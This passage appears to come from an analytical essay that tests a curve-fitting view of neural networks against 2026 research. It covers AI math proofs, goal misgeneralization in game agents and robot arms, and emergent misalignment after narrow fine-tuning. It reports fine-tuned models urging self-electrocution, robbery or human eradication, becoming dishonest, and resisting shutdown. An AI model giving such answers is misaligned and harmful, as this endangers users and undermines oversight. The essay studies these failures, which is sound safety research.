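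A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's release, 78 of 372.

The competence prediction, as stated, is therefore false. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence against it, because Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. The October proofs needed hardly any guidance, and their solutions could not have been among the training examples.

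### Recombining known steps

A defender of the curve-fitting view could reply that a new proof may consist entirely of old steps. Several mathematicians recognized familiar material in the AI proofs. Roman Sauer's favorite trick replaces one geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding it, along with two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeros of the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist who said that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The committee on the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly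 credited the earlier human work behind it.

Another October proof ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, a particularly disruptive kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that by early November, mathematicians working with AI models had posted ever-simpler versions. The undergraduate Kevin Barreto shortened the proof to three pages by using more classical tools. Andrew Granville, who had spent decades trying to prove the result, already had classical tools but lacked the right way to combine them.

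Describing a model's proof as a recombination of known techniques explains little. If mathematicians know 1,000 techniques and a proof uses ten of them in order, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and almost none of them produce a proof. Knowing that each technique appeared in the training data does not explain how the model chose among the sequences. On the program-synthesis account, the network reuses parts of programs it has learned, but this account did not predict which problems models would solve either.

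Recombination also doesn't explain every result. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a recursive construction. It uses neither of the two codes that Moshkovitz would have expected to see compared with it. Even an inventive construction has ordinary logical steps, but if that made a proof a recombination of known parts, no human proof would count as new.

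More importantly, making this reply means giving up the prediction it is supposed to defend. In 2025, critics treated the failure to combine separately learned skills as evidence of what these models lacked, and OMEGA tested whether models could combine them. Chollet did say in advance that language models blend what they have stored, but he also said they fail on tasks with no direct equivalent in their training data. If a blend can now include a proof that specialists failed to find for decades, calling a model's output a blend no longer implies a limit on what the model can do.

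### Searching with a checker

Search is a better explanation. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If a perfect checker examines every step and the model can try each one up to three times, the chance rises to 99.9%, even though the network's function is the same.

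Critics had described this possibility before 2026. When Davis and Marcus reported the Olympiad failures, they exempted Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which write proofs that a program can formally verify. They wrote that such a system can fail to find a proof but cannot produce a wrong one. Chollet had credited o3's success on his puzzles to search and learning during the test. The critics had already predicted failure for a network that answers without search or checking, and the 2026 results did not refute that prediction.

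But this explanation is limited, because a checker can only accept steps that the network proposes. If the network gives a crucial idea a probability of one in a billion, a million attempts have a 0.1% chance of finding it. An average of three hours per problem leaves little time for blind trial and error, so the network must have given the right ideas a far higher probability than chance, contrary to the competence prediction.

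It is also unclear how much checking took place. More than half of the October results came without a complete Lean proof, so the model, or some other process at OpenAI, must have judged whether those arguments worked. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten results. If the model did most of the checking itself, it had overcome what Davis and Marcus considered the most serious weakness of models, their inability to tell when they had failed.

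### Training on the model's own solutions

Reinforcement learning can also extend the range of the training data, because the model's own correct solutions in effect become new examples. After enough rounds, the model has trained on a large body of mathematics that no human wrote, and an open problem may be much closer to that material than to any published mathematics.

A curve fitter could reach problems far from its original data this way, in small steps, if it is usually right slightly beyond its data and something confirms each success before the next round. The distance prediction would then still hold, with distance measured from the model's latest checked solutions. Nobody has published a forecast that tests this, but someone with access to the training records could make one by measuring how similar each of the 4,000 open problems was to the problems solved in training, and then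 predicting which would be solved.

It gives less support to the competence prediction. A model can be rewarded for a solution only after producing it, so each new kind of example began as a solution that the model found without earlier examples of it. Pearl had ruled this out for systems that learn by trial and error. Earlier evidence also suggested that reinforcement learning would add only limited abilities, since the Qwen models in OMEGA learned to extend a familiar strategy but hardly ever to find a new one. Those models were small by current standards and trained on narrow sets of problems, which may be why their results were a poor guide to the models of 2026.

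We also don't know how much this kind of training contributed to each proof. Bubeck said the model behind the Erdős result had no fine-tuning for mathematics, which suggests that targeted practice was not always necessary. But a general model's training can include mathematical problems.

### Whether success in mathematics transfers

Gary Marcus called the Erdős result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), but he objects to what people infer from such results. In a post on X, he wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success on highly verifiable problems in mathematics automatically carries over to everything else. He added that outsiders did not know how many attempts had failed.

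The failed attempts matter less than they would on a multiple-choice test, where hiding enough failures can make guessing look like knowledge. Nobody finds a valid proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by guessing, however many times they try. The failures do matter for reliability, because based on the October figures, the model will probably fail on a new open problem of the kind OpenAI tried.

Marcus's point about transfer is stronger, but the original prediction still fails, because it was about fitted models in general and success in one domain is enough to refute it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already described the results up to July as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Marcus's reply supports a narrower prediction, that models will be competent beyond their training examples only where something can check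 their work easily and exactly.

Epoch AI's November 2026 tests of models on its own work provide some support for that. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. One would expect a model to rely on its first attempt if it has no checker to reject it, and a model that prefers its own output would be a poor substitute for a checker.

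However, research tasks also differ from open problems in that they require judgment about what matters to a particular organization. This may not be written down anywhere, and a new employee might fail at first for the same reason. The tests also covered only a few tasks at one organization. METR found in the same month that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. If that continues, the narrower prediction will fail too, unless its defenders can show that developers have found ways to check such work during training.

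## Game agents that pursue the wrong goal in changed levels

A model can violate the competence prediction by proving an open conjecture, or by staying skillful in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. The standard example of the second comes from a simple video game, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it to explain how AI systems can learn the wrong lesson from their training.

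### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, hitting an obstacle is fatal, and the only reward is a single coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always test an agent on new ones.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network agent to play a game from the pixels on the screen. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. They then moved the coin to random but reachable places. The agent still made its way past the obstacles to the far right and generally ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

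Other agents trained with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often the coin was randomly placed in training, the less often the agent skipped it to reach the end. Placing it randomly 2% of the time cut these failures to roughly a third.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but this is little evidence that it was pursuing the coin. A program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

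The simple program collected almost as many coins, so the coin count is not evidence of skill either. *coinrun videos*, a page of randomly selected runs, is better evidence. It shows the agent dodging monsters and obstacles, reaching the end, and waiting there without reward until time runs out.

### Competent and incompetent failure

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define it as a failure in which an agent can still do the intended task in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal, one that also fits its behavior in training. The network does not need to represent a goal internally. The reward can also be correct throughout, as it was in CoinRun, where the agent never earned anything for reaching the end without the coin. In the other kind of failure, the agent becomes incompetent and does nothing coherent.

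Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully and kept incurring penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included the rewards it had just received.

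The two failures can also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings. Improving this model should make the agent act incompetently less often, but an agent with the wrong goal will also get better at reaching that goal.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the CoinRun researchers never formally defined how low the reward must be to count as a failure. An agent that collects 59% of the coins might pass a loose standard even if the coins had no effect on its behavior.

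### Two rules that fit the same levels

When the coin is always at the right-hand end, "go to the coin" and "go right" produce the same actions and reward. The training data therefore cannot favor either rule, just as the eleven points could not determine the curve's value at x = 1.5. The curve-fitting view is correct about this, and someone who held it could have warned that the agent might fail if the coin were moved.

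A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse in a maze where the cheese is in the top left corner in all but a share α of the training levels. If the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, a mouse that always takes the best route to the corner falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. If training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible, a mouse that ignores the cheese can meet that criterion when α is no larger than ε.

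In two of the games they tested, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of levels. In a third game, the figure was about 1%. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had already made a large difference. At the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, an agent that ignores the coin would still pick up 59% of the moved coins, so moving 2% of the coins would reduce its total reward by at most 0.8%. The theorem gives conditions under which the wrong rule can survive training, but it doesn't establish whether the rule will survive.

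Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese falls short when the cheese is away from the corner, so it trained on more of those levels. The strongest version of this method worked even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished between the goals. But it required the best possible score, and in one game a version that estimated this score did worse than ordinary training.

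Armstrong and colleagues instead kept both rules as candidates. Their algorithm used unrewarded play in the changed levels to construct the two goals, and a person could then choose between them by comparing two images. With the right goal selected and some further training, the agent got 71.70% of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

The curve-fitting view gives no reason to expect the agent to stay skillful while ignoring the coin, and Chollet's expectation that models "break in absurd ways" on unfamiliar inputs suggests that it would lose its skill. But someone who holds the view can reasonably reply that only the coin had moved, and that the monsters and obstacles came from the same generator as before. If the fitted function hardly depends on the coin, moving it should hardly change the output. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence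 against the competence prediction than the mathematical proofs are, although it does show that an agent can fail on OOD inputs without becoming incompetent.

The experiment with the spheres also fits this reply. Flipping the view changed the whole image, but when the partner took the wrong route, each image still looked fairly ordinary. Distance from the training data may therefore help predict whether an agent will stay competent, but not which of two equally successful rules it has learned.

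### Whether "goal" adds anything to "spurious feature"

One could object that the right-hand end of a CoinRun level is just a spurious feature, like the water behind a waterbird. Shah and colleagues accept the comparison and say that a classifier that detects snow instead of wolves can be seen as having a misgeneralized goal. The choice between the two descriptions matters only if they lead to different predictions about how the agent will behave when the levels are changed further.

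Koch and colleagues made one such change by letting the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. If its goal was to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The network's second output, an estimate of future reward, was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect it. The network had learned two different wrong rules, and "keeps moving right" predicted its actions better than the goal of reaching the wall.

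A goal was also the worse description of agents' behavior in a maze experiment. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then had it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, so it seemed to be looking for yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Agents trained to find a yellow line mostly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over a yellow gem.

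A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had learned to detect the target mainly through one of these color channels, and that which one it used was arbitrary. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Knowing which channel an agent used was therefore more informative than describing it as wanting yellow things or lines, although much of the variation remained unexplained.

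The goal description does better in Keys and Chests, where an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and each chest uses up a key. Koch and colleagues trained the agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. "Collects keys" predicts these detours in any maze layout, while calling keys a spurious feature doesn't specify how the agent will respond to them. But the game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes got stuck trying to reach them, which looks more like moving toward anything shaped like a key than trying to collect keys.

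A later version of Koch and colleagues' paper calculates how probable a path through a grid would be if the agent were heading for some particular square, and how probable it would be if the agent were reacting to the neighboring square by a fixed rule. A path to the target's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The researchers had scripted these paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the results show that the method can distinguish them, not that the CoinRun agent had a goal.

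The word "goal" is therefore useful when an agent finds new routes to the same result. Researchers still have to run further tests to identify that result, and sometimes a simpler rule fits the agent's behavior better.

### Which rule training selects

Koch and colleagues suspected that the CoinRun agent learned to go right because that is a simple rule for choosing actions. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralization does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal. They also designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how common it is. The agent that followed its partner was an exception. According to *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, its failure appeared without any effort to produce it.

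Chance can determine which rule an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who tested a few dozen agents would probably have missed it.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar split among 79 small language models that learned to turn statements into yes/no questions. In training, the models could succeed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "The dog that can bark will run", only the second rule gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" All the models were perfect on sentences like those in training, but on sentences that separated the rules they formed two clusters, one for each rule.

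Other agents pursue the wrong goal only in part. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Training games were so short that monsters were almost always present. In longer games, the agent kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone, but it still collected apples.

More varied training data can lead a model to learn the intended rule even when a shortcut always works in training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that could either learn an abstract rule or rely on which words usually filled which role. When each word always had the same role in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed once the roles were reversed, while models with a larger vocabulary succeeded, possibly because a larger vocabulary means the model must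 store more associations to use the shortcut but does not make the rule any longer.

### Language models and robot arms

Agents that take instructions in words can fail in the same way. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables. Each example showed the model requesting the unknown values and then giving the answer. When they prompted it to evaluate 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. It could do the sum, but it behaved as if at least one question had to come first.

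Recent evidence comes from robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that when researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a robot arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. The arm also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

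Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six robot models with two changes that together separate three possible rules:

| What guides the arm | The requested object has moved | The scene is the same but the request is new |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar scene | Goes to the object's old place | Goes to the place for the original task |
| The wording of the request | Goes to the object's old place | Goes to the new object's place in training |
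| The object in the image | Goes to the object | Goes to the new object |

When the object moved, five of the models almost always went to its old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the object in 42 of 200 attempts. Under the second change, three models followed the scene, while π0.5 and two related models mostly followed the wording. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) had suggested that such models learn movements tied to particular coordinates, and that the scene selects the movement. That fits the three models that followed the scene but not the other three.

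Zhang and colleagues then looked inside π0.5 and found that it had learned a correct rule alongside the wrong one. One pathway used the object's name to find it in the image, while another led directly from the instruction to the movement. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the first pathway reduced this to zero, and blocking the second raised it to 64. With the second pathway blocked, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Both pathways lead to the same place in those scenes, so training on them did little to remove either one.

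Zhang and colleagues strengthened the first pathway and suppressed the second, without retraining. This raised the share of attempts in which the arm reached a moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share of completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%.

These arms' failures don't fit neatly into either category. The arms move as skillfully as before, but an arm pursuing the salad dressing would have no reason to grasp at empty air. Describing the arm as repeating a learned movement predicts that failure better than describing it as pursuing a goal.

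## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

We can test the distance prediction directly by fine-tuning a model on examples about one subject and checking whether its answers on other subjects change. If the network fits its data locally, those answers should hardly change.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash quickly, and advocated eradicating humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nature published a version of their paper in January 2026.

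*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had preregistered. A second model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

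In one control, Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes another control, in which the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. That model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

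Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on eight datasets of incorrect advice, each covering a different subject, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight caused broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

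This looks like a clear failure of the distance prediction. Changing one data value also greatly changed the earlier polynomial's values outside the range of its data, but those changes were meaningless, while the fine-tuned models gave coherent answers that were bad in a recognizable way. Defending the distance prediction requires showing that the unrelated questions were closer to the training data than they look.

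### Misalignment or lost ability

A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning damaged the models' abilities, which made their answers worse. Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to distinguish harmful behavior from lost ability. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content, using only questions outside the training subject. They measured ability separately, with tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

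If r is how often a model shows a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it does so afterward, the benchmark reports

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, counts as 0.5. The control models stayed near zero, so neither the evaluation questions nor fine-tuning in general caused the change.

Averaged over behaviors and datasets, the change in behavior ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of ability, so damage to the model may explain part of its change. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 points but still changed by 0.306, which is hard to explain as damage. Like the game agents that ignored the coin, it mostly kept its abilities while its behavior changed.

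The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions. Averaged over these eight models, fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but the discrimination score rose by 0.18. Models with the same rate can also be misaligned in different ways. Among pairs with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

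Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its design, because in 48 of its 64 layers the fine-tuning method did not change the parts that move information between words.

### Distance in the original model's representation

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and that the unrelated questions differ in how close they are to the training data. To measure distance, they used the model before fine-tuning, recorded the activity in a middle layer at the end of each training prompt, and averaged it across prompts. A new prompt's distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity between its own activity and that average.

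Li and colleagues tested this on 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with language models, choosing prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil). The researchers then sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' average scores. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. For the original models, the correlation was −0.07.

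They also changed the format of the training data without changing its content. In one dataset, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such unpopular tastes also causes misalignment. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Across the models and datasets they tried, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice or chat format. This fits the distance prediction, because the test questions are also ordinary chat.

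### What the correlation leaves out

This is closer to a real test of the curve-fitting view than most appeals to distance, because the distances come from the model before fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after scoring the answers, though the correlation also appeared in many other layers. And for a Gemma model trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign when they used straight-line distance instead of the angle.

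The scores are also rough. The researchers scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the judge's.

Averaging over groups makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. Suppose the correlation between distance and harmfulness is −0.23 for single prompts, so that distance accounts for about 5% of the variation and the rest is unrelated scatter. Averaging 20 prompts cuts the scatter to a twentieth of its size but barely changes the variation due to distance. The two are then about equal, and the correlation between averages is −0.73. A weak relationship could therefore have produced the headline figure, although some of the scatter would come from the judge's errors.

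Better forecasts for single questions are possible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fitted a formula that predicts a question's score after fine-tuning from the activity the question produced in the model beforehand. On questions left out of the fit, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. But fitting it requires scores from a model that has already become misaligned.

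Distance may partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, which make up eight of the 12 combinations, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and they also leave more room for a harmful answer. Insecure code showed no such pattern, so open-endedness can't explain all the results.

Distance also failed to predict harmfulness when Li and colleagues changed the text of a question but kept its meaning. They paraphrased each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions or added random tokens at the end. This changed the harmfulness scores a lot, but the scores' correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction that they fitted to the earlier harmfulness scores correlated better with the new scores, at 0.33 to 0.75.

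The most serious limit is that the headline distances depend only on the prompts, not on the answers the model learns to give. A dataset with the same medical questions and correct answers would have exactly the same distances, yet Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on good advice. Distance therefore helps predict which prompts will show the strongest change in behavior, but not whether the model will start recommending crimes or simply give better medical advice.

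### A character the model already represents

The persona account tries to explain how the model's behavior will change. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of writer. According to this account, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to respond as a malicious or reckless character on every subject. The account also explains the security-course control, because a teacher who writes vulnerable code for students is not malicious.

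Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity down into many separate features, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They called the one with the strongest effect the toxic persona. Adding it to the original model's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

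Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented. Some of the resulting models produced written reasoning about taking on a "bad boy persona".

Nadaf found further evidence in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Before any fine-tuning, the model processed identical text after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Its activity differed between the two prompts along a few directions, which were similar across four subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the same few directions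 to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the behavior spread. It covers only one model, and in that model the security-course control did not work as it had in GPT-4o. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while training on the security-course version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

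Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on human-written documents with the same content did not. Like Li and colleagues' change of format, this suggests that the form of the training data matters as well as the kind of character it implies.

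### Objections to the persona account

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a general evil persona. When they instructed four of the original models to act evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely, from −0.66 to 0.69.

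They also compared the directions in which each dataset shifted a model's activity. In the Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. If one evil character caused both effects, removing that direction should have lowered the rate.

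These results are evidence against the idea that a single character takes over completely. They are compatible with the idea of several characters, each affecting some answers more than others. This second idea is harder to refute, and we can use it to predict behavior only if we identify the characters before training.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, use the persona account to predict how far a trained habit will spread, with a different measure of distance. They taught two models habits such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, each time under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). Before training, they measured how far the model's activity under each system prompt was from its activity with no system prompt, which they took to represent its default persona. Habits trained under more distant prompts tended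 to stay more confined to those prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

They then reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014 by training a model to respond under a playful system prompt as it did by default. When they next taught the model to flatter users under the playful prompt, its flattery rate there differed from its rate under other prompts by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. In this case the distance and persona explanations are compatible, because the distance is between personas.

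*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code had different effects on copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some became more misaligned, and others became slightly safer. If the model's history matters, then the dataset and its distance from the test questions are not enough to predict the effect of fine-tuning.

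### Bird names and other surprising datasets

In late 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could change a model's behavior broadly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then generally acted as if it were from the 19th century.

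The rules "use old names for birds" and "write as someone in the 19th century" fit the training examples equally well, much as many curves fit the same eleven points. We would expect a local curve fitter to learn the first rule. The persona account makes the second more plausible, but we can't use it to predict how often a model will learn that rule.

Such effects can also appear in commercial models. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used a dataset of business skills to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found that it had made the model more dishonest.

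Ye and colleagues then searched automatically for more cases, looking for small datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They found 6,575. On a sample of 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers who read the data predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model reached 86%.

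These figures don't apply to ordinary training data, because the search favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict. It is also easier to recognize a side effect in a test where random guessing is right half the time than to think of one unprompted. Even so, the results suggest that training data contains clues to its side effects that experts mostly miss.

### Forecasting 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of behavior. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and willingness to take risks, and tried to strengthen each one in up to three models by four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. After each attempt, they measured how all the other traits had changed. They then compared several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning:

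| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
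| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

The best forecast came from running the same training on other models, which requires no theory of why the side effects occur. The forecast in the third row of the table did as well as the system prompt without using any information about the trait being trained, so much of the change was a general drift that did not depend on the trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was toward the model as it was before assistant training, with a correlation of 0.88 across the traits. Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo some of that training.

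Hunter and colleagues gave Claude different assumptions to reason from, but none was clearly better than giving it no theory. Two were close to the curve-fitting view: that fine-tuning teaches surface style, and that it picks up the simplest feature that fits the examples. Another was the persona account. The correlations for all the assumptions ranged from 0.21 to 0.35.

Some side effects were the opposite of what human psychology suggests. Training for cooperation made the models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is partly right but far from complete. For example, it does not explain why the side effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42 when both methods targeted the same trait.

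They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, also overlap in meaning, so not every side effect is OOD generalization.

Measurements on other models can also help forecast how far a single behavior will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. They measured the rates of these answers on the same transformed scale on which image classifiers' old and new accuracies fall on a line. For each pair of subjects, the rates also fell close to one line across models and training settings. When they left out one model and predicted its rates from the other models, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattery.

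Flattery was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject. Changing the learning rate or adding weight decay generally reduced a behavior on new subjects only by weakening it on the training subject too. Updating only the last three layers did make unsafe answers spread less for a given rate on the training subject, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't yet know why.

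## What each framing has led people to conclude about AI safety

Before releasing a model, developers need some idea of how it will behave in situations nobody tested. Two descriptions of training have led people to opposite expectations about that behavior.

### A fitted function without hidden aims

In 2024, the programmer Zack M. Davis used the curve-fitting view to question a fear common among AI safety researchers, that training might produce a network with aims of its own. The argument can be written in five steps:

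1. A trained network is a function fitted to examples.
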